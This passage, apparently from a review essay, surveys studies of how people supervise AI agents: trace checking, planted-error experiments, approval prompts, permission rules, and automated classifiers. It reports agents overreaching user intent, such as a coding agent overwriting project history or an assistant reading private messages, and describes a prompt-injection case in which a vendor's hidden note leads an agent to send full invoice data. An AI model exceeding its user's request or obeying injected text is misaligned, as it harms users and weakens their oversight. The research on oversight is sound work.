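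Suggestions are harder for users to monitor, because they can't see the ones an assistant decides against. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) describe SpotMe, an extension they built that records some of these decisions. It tracks a user's screen, speech and mouse while they explore a page of data, and regularly decides whether to stay silent, ask if they want help or help at once. The user can open a record of what SpotMe noticed, what help it considered and why it held back. Separate settings limit what it may observe, how much it may intervene and which kinds of help it may give.

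All 16 participants agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand SpotMe. Nine left all its ways of observing switched on, but four of those nine still wanted it to ask first or stay silent. A single switch for "more" or "less" assistance would not have let them make that choice. One participant turned off SpotMe's interpretations of the data, and another worried that its suggestions about where to look next would create "a certain agenda". Participants also had to predict what some of the settings would do, then change them and watch, which tests a control more directly than asking how it feels. But they did all this in one session of about 90 minutes on a researcher's computer, so their choices may not last. The record contains the model's explanations of its decisions, which may not match how it reached them, and it can't list help that the model never generated as an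 option.

These designs also require time and attention. The students took nearly 13 minutes on average to choose a monitor with WebSeek, and many people use a browser agent to avoid spending that time.

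## Experiments in which people watch and check an agent

Someone who doesn't want to spend that time can hand the task to an agent and supervise it, either by watching it work or by checking the result afterwards. Researchers have tested both, and in most of the experiments they knew what had gone wrong, so they could tell whether people noticed, which they can't learn from clicks and acceptance rates.

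### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

A dark pattern is a page design that steers people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked consent box. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern and an ordinary task, such as buying paper towels or cancelling a membership. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight.

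The agent was Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI and the most cautious of six agents that the researchers had first tested on the same sites. Participants watched recordings of Operator at work, with its written plan next to the video, and could pause at any time. The researchers counted letting the video run as approval and skipping the rest as disagreement. The table gives some of the avoidance rates, meaning the share of people who avoided the dark pattern.

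| Dark pattern | What the test site did | Alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default | Pre-ticked a box agreeing to personalised adverts | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | Worded a consent box confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Hiding information | Slipped an extra product into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced disclosure | Made subscribers share personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Buried a data-sharing clause in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
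| Social proof | Advertised "300+ bought in past month" | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Forced registration | Demanded an account before a comment | 40.0% | 25.0% |

According to the paper's text, people were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. Its full table shows that avoidance rose in 10 tasks, fell in 2 and stayed at 100% in 4, so the figure of 14 is right only if the 4 ties count as improvements. Average avoidance across the 16 patterns rose from 72% to about 85%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition. The drop for social proof amounts to one person, and the percentages for forced registration are consistent with 4 of 10 people avoiding it alone and 3 of 12 avoiding it while supervising.

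Some reasonable choices also count as failures in the scoring. On the registration site, participants could avoid the dark pattern only by abandoning the comment, so anyone who was happy to open an account counted as manipulated. To avoid it on the social proof site, they had to buy paper plates without the popularity label, even if they preferred the labelled ones for another reason.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the people. In the earlier test, Operator had avoided eleven of the patterns without help. It had stopped to ask the user on the other five, which were the bad default, the trick question, the forced disclosure, the hidden clause and the forced registration. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants could avoid the first eleven by doing nothing. Their avoidance rate was above 90% on each of those. On the five where they had to make a decision,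 it averaged 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone. Operator's pauses may have caused much of that improvement by drawing attention to the right part of the page.

### Looking where the agent looks

Participants avoided more dark patterns when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. When asked after each task, they said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone.

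Tang and colleagues attribute the increase in avoidance to a cautious habit. Participants mostly accepted what Operator did until it surprised them, for instance by agreeing to terms without scrolling through them, and then they often stopped the task. Stopping can help a person avoid a manipulation they never identified. From participants' explanations, the researchers counted 17 cases of successful avoidance in which someone had missed the dark pattern because of the video's pace or the limited view.

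When nothing surprised them, some participants looked only where the agent looked. Four said they had paid attention only to the product Operator selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, but later went back to the website, thought the bags might be too small and would not have chosen them. People can therefore consider fewer options even when the software hides none. For example, a couch buyer who watches an agent open one listing might notice that the colour is wrong but miss a better couch two rows down on the same screen.

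The recordings may have made this worse, because participants could not scroll around in a video, while a live user could take over and look. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the video, and 13 had to guess why Operator had done something. The difference in awareness is also only seven percentage points. But participants answered questions about manipulative design after every task, so they probably became more alert to it than ordinary users would be.

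Participants were willing to delegate filling in forms and searching, but many wanted the agent to stop when it had several reasonable options. "Tell me what are the top 3 choices," one said. Confirmation requests in current products mostly come later, when the agent is about to buy or send something.

### A small error in the price of a ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked for a large technology company and knew about agents. They used Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research that lets users edit its plan, watch it live, take over and read a trace.

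In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once and could step in whenever they wanted. Among the attempts that finished, participants and the agent together produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve answers to a question about the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium question was how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

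The calculation is simple if the two-year-old gets in free:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − cost of the passes

The difficulty is in the prices, which at the aquarium vary by day. The following figures are invented to show how much depends on them, with passes at $370:

| Prices used | Daily tickets for four visits | Saving from the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adults $35, child $25 (a guess) | $380 | $10 |
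| Adults $35, child $20 (the real price) | $360 | −$10 |
| Weekend prices: adults $38, child $22 | $392 | $22 |
| Resident prices: adults $30, child $18 | $312 | −$58 |

A guess that is off by $5 makes a loss of $10 look like a saving of $10, so the family buys passes it shouldn't. In the study, Magentic-UI guessed the child's price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The aquarium's site gives Washington state residents their discount only if they tick a box, so Magentic-UI also assumed that the family lived outside the state. Two participants noticed this, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

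Reading the trace didn't always help either. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for side dishes. The participant believed the trace, according to which the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many people looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely, so they could miss a plausible error, such as a saving that was wrong by $20.

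### Three ways to present a trace

Participants found the original trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ones. The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions. The second was a short text that justified the answer and linked to screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests.

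Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, used each design to judge two wrong results and one right one:

| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong results | Correct verdicts on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People caught more errors with the text with links than with the flowchart, but they also doubted more right answers, so the links may simply have made them more suspicious. They did better at both with the checklist, but took longest. Each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the differences may be due to how hard the questions were.

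People who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable. The agent had chosen a sensible site, search terms and order of steps, but had made a mistake in the details of one step. Flowcharts probably did worst because they show the process but hide those details. However, people also felt lost when a design left out the process.

Several participants praised the list of assumptions because it reminded them that the agent could have done something else. One criticized citations, saying, "We can only validate by the path they go through."

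### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the evidence, and each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the original. Two of the four results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely.

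The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the d from Xu and colleagues' experiment on one-sided summaries with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the old interface, s is the spread of individual results (the pooled standard deviation), and J is a correction slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences. When people correctly caught an error, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one, and the spread was 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference by the spread gives −0.67, and the correction makes it −0.65. The minus sign means that people took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

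| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, all results | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Most of the intervals include zero, which means the data are compatible with no effect. Even the gain in speed could be due to chance. That gain also applies only to errors that people found. Across all results, people saved about 12 seconds.

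People caught 13 of 24 errors with each interface, according to a calculation from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected none of the right results, compared with two with the old one. People who missed an error felt surer that the answer was right when they used the new interface.

The green ticks may be to blame. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. This is realistic, since software that writes its own checklist can repeat its mistakes there. A checklist would help people catch more errors if something other than the agent filled it in. Letting participants use the web freely may also have hidden a benefit, because many redid the task themselves, which few people would do at home.

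### When people change their minds about what is correct

Researchers need a fixed definition of an error to calculate a catch rate, but people supervising an agent often don't have one. In the opening study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to adjust their scoring as participants changed their requests. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had found five tuna recipes out of six and called this "probably good enough". Of the three people who realised that aquarium prices vary by day, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

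*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports the same behaviour among the 20 people who worked with CowPilot on 400 web tasks. Some asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they preferred one only when they saw the agent choosing another. People often discover what they want by looking at what is available. Someone buying a couch, for example, may not know that low armrests matter to them until they see high ones.

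This makes it harder to delegate everything at the start. An agent can follow the original request perfectly and still return a result that its user would have rejected halfway through. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a test that inserts a new message partway through a web task and checks whether the agent follows the updated request. The users are simulated, so the test measures how the agent handles a change of mind, but not whether a real person would see enough to change their mind.

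Standard tests of agents usually avoid the problem by choosing one answer as correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later used a question about the Seattle Children's Museum whose accepted answer is a saving of $61. Magentic-UI gave that answer by assuming that the family lived in Washington, the opposite of what it assumed at the aquarium. This was the easiest assumption because the museum lists all its prices on one page. The accepted answer would be wrong for a family from Oregon. The researchers therefore expect that people will still have to review results as models improve.

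### People using an agent for the first time

Novices have more basic difficulties than technology workers do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent do 62 tasks with Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. The participants planned a holiday, made slides or budgeted $2,000 for their own development, and said what they were thinking as they worked.

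Most of the 31 participants were impressed, and the average usability ratings were mostly good or excellent. But many didn't have an accurate idea of what the agent could do and what it was doing. Some gave it only the first step of a task and found it treated this as the whole job. Others felt their opening request had to be perfect. Fourteen participants ran into at least one technical error, and many didn't realise when Operator's browsing had failed. Operator often froze without a message, so people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

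Participants also misunderstood some of the controls. Operator asked people to press "Take Over" to sign in to a slide-making site, and one participant thought the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Manus accepted new instructions while it worked, but some people didn't notice this or worried that a message would disrupt its work. One participant said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these people had more causal power than they knew how to use.

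People did not trust the agents with everything. Some refused to hand over their Google password, and many wanted to choose flights themselves because their preferences were too complicated to write down. One person was less willing to trust the agent because it planned a holiday without asking about beds or the view. Asking would have given this person more say in the plan. Long traces of the agents' work helped less. Some people enjoyed following them, others ignored them, and one called Manus's log "non-stop spewing".

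The study had no comparison group and no planted errors, so it can't show how often novices accept a wrong result. But people gave good ratings to software whose failures they sometimes didn't recognise, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well the software works.

### What a better agent would change

The agents in these experiments are now old. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT in 2025, and people in the two later studies judged results that Magentic-UI had produced using GPT-4o or GPT-5. A current agent would probably freeze less and find the child's ticket price more often, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's products. It is less clear that people have become better at supervising agents.

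An experiment with planted errors can separate the two, because the researchers decide what goes wrong, however good the model is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with a coding agent, giving 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious error that automatic checks revealed, and in two it had a silent error that passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

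People fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required check, but often the extra step couldn't have exposed the error, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should be zero. In five cases people produced evidence of the error but failed to recognise it.

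The same distinction applies in a browser. If an agent copies the wrong depth for a couch, a person can catch the error by opening the shop's page but not by rereading the agent's summary. A log might record both as checking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar shortcut among working developers, who treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

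In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people's knowledge of the subject affected how many silent errors they fixed, but their experience with agents did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Browser users may therefore be better at supervising an agent when it buys something they know well than when it arranges a first mortgage, where a mistake would cost far more.

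An obvious error seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the "learned carelessness" described in earlier automation research.

Software could help by choosing better moments for the agent to stop. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that models trained on people's past interventions became better at predicting when someone would step in, and that users rated an agent that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. But the training data record when people did step in, which may not be when they should have. In the aquarium task, for example, several people let a guessed ticket price pass, so a model trained on their behavior would have learned not to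 stop for one.

Telling people what they missed may work better. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of the increase. Participants' confidence hardly changed. Browser users seldom get such feedback. For example, the family with the aquarium passes would have to look up the child's price to find out that they had lost $10.

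## Experiments and company data on approving an agent's actions

People who look only at an agent's finished work often miss its mistakes, and by then the agent may have already spent their money. A confirmation request lets them stop an action before the agent takes it. Designers have to decide how often the agent should ask and what each request should show, but these decisions matter little if people approve everything.

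### When to ask

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to find a couch and get it ready to order. Checking every step takes the buyer about as long as doing the work, but if the buyer checks only the result, an early mistake can spoil every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to find the fastest schedule of checks between these extremes.

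They began by watching eight people use existing agents, and found that most of them dealt with errors in the same way. People first confirmed whether the latest result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the record to diagnose the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model adds up the time this takes. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j, the expected time from then until the end of the task is:

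T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ qₘ · [D · (m − i) + F + R · (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

- **C** is the time the user needs to confirm a result.
- **P** is the probability that every step since the last check is right.
- **qₘ** is the probability that the first mistake is in step m. The sum runs over all the steps since the last check.
- **D** is the time the user needs to inspect one step when looking for the mistake.
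- **F** is the time the user needs to explain the correction.
- **R** is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- **V(j)** is the expected time remaining after step j if all later checks come at the best moments.

This version assumes that all steps take equally long, while the original lets each value vary by step. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total.

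If ten steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With C at 10 seconds, D at 3 seconds and R at 10 seconds, the formula puts the checks after steps 4, 7 and 10. This example leaves out F because it adds the same amount on average wherever the checks are. The table shows the seconds spent on checking and repairs, not counting the agent's first run.

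| | Check only at the end | Check after steps 4, 7 and 10 | Check every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| One mistake, in step 2 | 116 | 76 | 123 |
| One mistake, in step 9 | 67 | 66 | 123 |
| Average over all possible runs | 96 | 71 | 126 |

If the agent enters the wrong maximum width in step 2, a buyer who checks only at the end spends 10 seconds seeing that the couch is too wide and 6 seconds finding out why. The agent then redoes nine steps, which takes 90 seconds, and the buyer needs another 10 seconds to confirm the new result. If the buyer also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps. The extra checks save almost no time when the mistake comes late, and they waste 20 seconds when there is no mistake.

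Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. As in the worked example, the benefit depended on where the mistake was. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

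The simulated agent made a mistake in six of the seven tasks that each person supervised. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, so more of the checks would waste time. In a simulation of a 16-step task, the model placed a single check at the end once each step was 99% reliable. A model based only on time will therefore include fewer checks as agents improve, even for an order that nobody can cancel. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

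The model also assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they see one. In the opening study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as wrong. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The other three were in the cooking game, where people saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

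### Do people refuse dangerous actions?

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting of Claude Code, its coding agent. The software now passes most risky actions to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them, instead of asking users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That figure can't show whether they were paying attention, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with planted errors.

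A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
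|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers as a backup to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. But some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

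Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and several choices in the test favoured the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which leaves out the ambiguous cases where context matters most. Anthropic also gives no false refusal rate for the experiment. In a different test, described in the earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by the company's employees. The classifier's advantage on obvious dangers is probably real, but it may be larger or smaller in other work.

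These were all coding tasks, and coding prompts can be unusually hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, actions had run without anyone being asked, in some cases because users had switched off all the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever that file contains. A request to buy a named couch for $849 is much easier to understand, so browser users might do better than the testers did, though they might do just as badly by the fiftieth request. Anthropic announced in October that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but its published data cover only Claude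 Code.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, but even these answers suggest that much approval is routine. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. An agent that learned from routine approvals would stop asking about the actions for which its user had stopped reading the requests.

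### Rules that users write in advance

People could avoid a long series of approval requests by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Someone buying a couch might tell the agent never to spend money without asking and never to delete anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what they had asked and 7 overreached, or went beyond the request. The overreaching actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

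One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged beforehand. The third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
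| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions, mainly because they rarely made a firm rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Because of the "ask" rules, they had to decide on most of the overreaching actions themselves, and they approved 133 of those 199 requests (67%). People in the group that decided on every action approved 40% of the same seven kinds of action.

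The two approval rates aren't directly comparable, because the count of refusals leaves out actions that people had already blocked with "never" rules. Even with those actions included, the group stopped only 40% overall. Yan's experiment doesn't explain why people approved so much. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases. In a questionnaire before the task, people had also named actions that the assistant should never take, yet some approved such actions when asked. They approved 24 of these 56 requests.

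"Ask" was still a reasonable choice. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride people needed and the lounge pass they hadn't asked for. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only two actions that day, both overreaching, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule. Twenty-three of the 35 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

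The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or data at risk. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The shortfall compared with the first group remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the one compared with the automatic review did not. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that let the most through.

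People might find narrower rules easier to commit to. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a permission system that offers more than "allow once" and "always allow". When an agent wants to email a brochure, the user can permit all future emails to that recipient with files from that folder, and the system asks again if the agent tries a different recipient or folder. A couch buyer could permit orders under $900 from four named shops. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the ordinary version, and 15 preferred the new system. In a separate test on recorded tool calls, the system caught 99.4% of the steps that went beyond a permission. Its protection would still depend on how well the person chose the folder or shop.

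### What the approval screen shows

A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier action by the agent. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice details into a file, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

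To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this one. Each person saw 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, on one of four screens. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth organised the third screen's facts around the consequence, with a sentence stating that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows. The user still had to decide whether that was allowed.

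| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Each time the screen showed more information, people approved fewer unsafe requests but also refused slightly more harmless ones. The d′ values in the table, calculated from the published counts with everyone's decisions pooled, also rise with each screen. So the fuller screens helped people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, and didn't just make them more suspicious.

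Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether organising them helped further. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence screen did no better than the log when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, with people approving 7 of 30 such requests with each.

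Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone whose agent makes one bad request in a thousand would probably read even a good approval screen less and less carefully. Hossain and colleagues also note that people might trust an incorrect summary of consequences. Their design bases the summary on a separate record of the agent's actions, never the agent's own account, so it avoids the weakness of a checklist that copies the agent's mistakes.

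For a couch purchase, a consequence screen might show that the order ships to the buyer's previous address and that the shop doesn't accept returns, next to the buyer's own words, "must be returnable". Current browser products show approval requests at roughly the right moment for this, just before the agent buys something or sends a message, but a short description of the next click would be close to the weakest of the four screens.

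Even with a good approval screen, people need time to check an agent's work. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some errors were silent, meaning that they passed the automatic checks. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Most confirmation requests resemble these tasks, because the agent asks for approval when it hasn't detected a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to users isn't enough to make them meaningfully responsible for the result.

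In the same study, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught an error. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed another, ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. Asking users how carefully they checked may therefore reveal more than asking how sure they are, at least when comparing a person's answer with their usual one.

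### Approving a plan

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and people seem to take that decision more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains choices a person can disagree with, which a single command often doesn't. Some users may also reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea. In either case they are influencing what the agent does, but the 39% figure doesn't show how many bad plans users accepted.

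In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight, paying a credit card bill and arranging a television repair. The agent, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Only some people could edit the plan, and only some could approve or correct each action. Half of the tasks came with a flawed plan.

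The researchers asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as well calibrated if a person trusted a plan that experts had rated fully correct, or distrusted one that experts hadn't. People who took part could fix flawed plans and wrong actions, which improved the results, but taking part didn't make their trust better calibrated. It also required more mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made a good plan worse.

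He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. The agent turned each main step of the plan into a single action, so if a step contained two actions, the agent could skip one even though the plan read well. However, the experiment didn't compare convincing plans with unconvincing ones, so it supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Current agents use newer models and would make fewer such mistakes, but they also write more fluent plans, which would make a flawed plan more convincing.

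Experienced users describe something similar. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result later. One estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes. Another said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

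Reading the plans more carefully wouldn't have solved every problem. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki. No one could have spotted the restriction from the plan itself. A couch buyer would have the same problem with a plan to "compare well-reviewed grey three-seaters and choose the best value". The plan sounds sensible whichever couch the agent chooses, and the buyer can't tell from it that the best one is too wide for the stairwell.

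Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions separately and lets people comment on each part. Sixteen developers who tried it reported more control than with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, and more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took longer to review the plans. A browser agent's list might include "delivery to the ground floor" or "no preference between fabric and leather", which a buyer could correct in seconds.

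### Stopping harm and knowing what the user wants

On this evidence, automated checks may protect people better than the approvals they give when tired. The classifier in Anthropic's test caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Hossain and colleagues found a similar benefit when they let their monitoring software block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. When the monitor had incomplete records, it also blocked many harmless actions.

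The opposing view is that such checks can stop harmful actions but can't determine which hotel the user wanted. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic itself. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user intended. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" hadn't asked Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers called the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. Li and colleagues add that a model's judgements are hard to inspect and to adapt to one person's wishes.

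In the design Anthropic describes in that post, the classifier also receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so that hostile text in them can't influence it. A classifier built this way could detect that an agent was about to pay for a hotel nobody had asked for, but it couldn't compare that hotel with the others on the page.

The two sides partly disagree about whom to compare the classifier with. It does very well compared with someone on their fiftieth approval prompt, but may be worse than someone who reads every request carefully, as Anthropic conceded in an earlier post. Some people do review carefully, but the surveys and experiments suggest that few remain careful for long.

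They also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In Yan's experiment, the automatic review flagged all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. On the first view, people overrode a good filter. But the action they approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 37 of 44 people allowed. Many of them may have thought it was a good idea. Each of those approvals counts as a failure in the experiment because the call wasn't part of the assigned task, but only the participants could say whether they wanted it.

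The evidence favours automatically blocking dangerous actions that are recognisable without knowing the user, such as sending a password to a stranger. But a classifier would not stop an agent from booking a clean, affordable hotel on the wrong side of town, because the booking breaks no rule. The usual confirmation request does little better if it names only that hotel. An agent that asked fewer questions about safety could use the interruption to show three hotels instead, which some of the people who supervised Operator had asked for. Researchers could test this by planting a harmless but unwanted choice and counting how many people change it when they see one option and when they see three.

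## Usage records and product documentation

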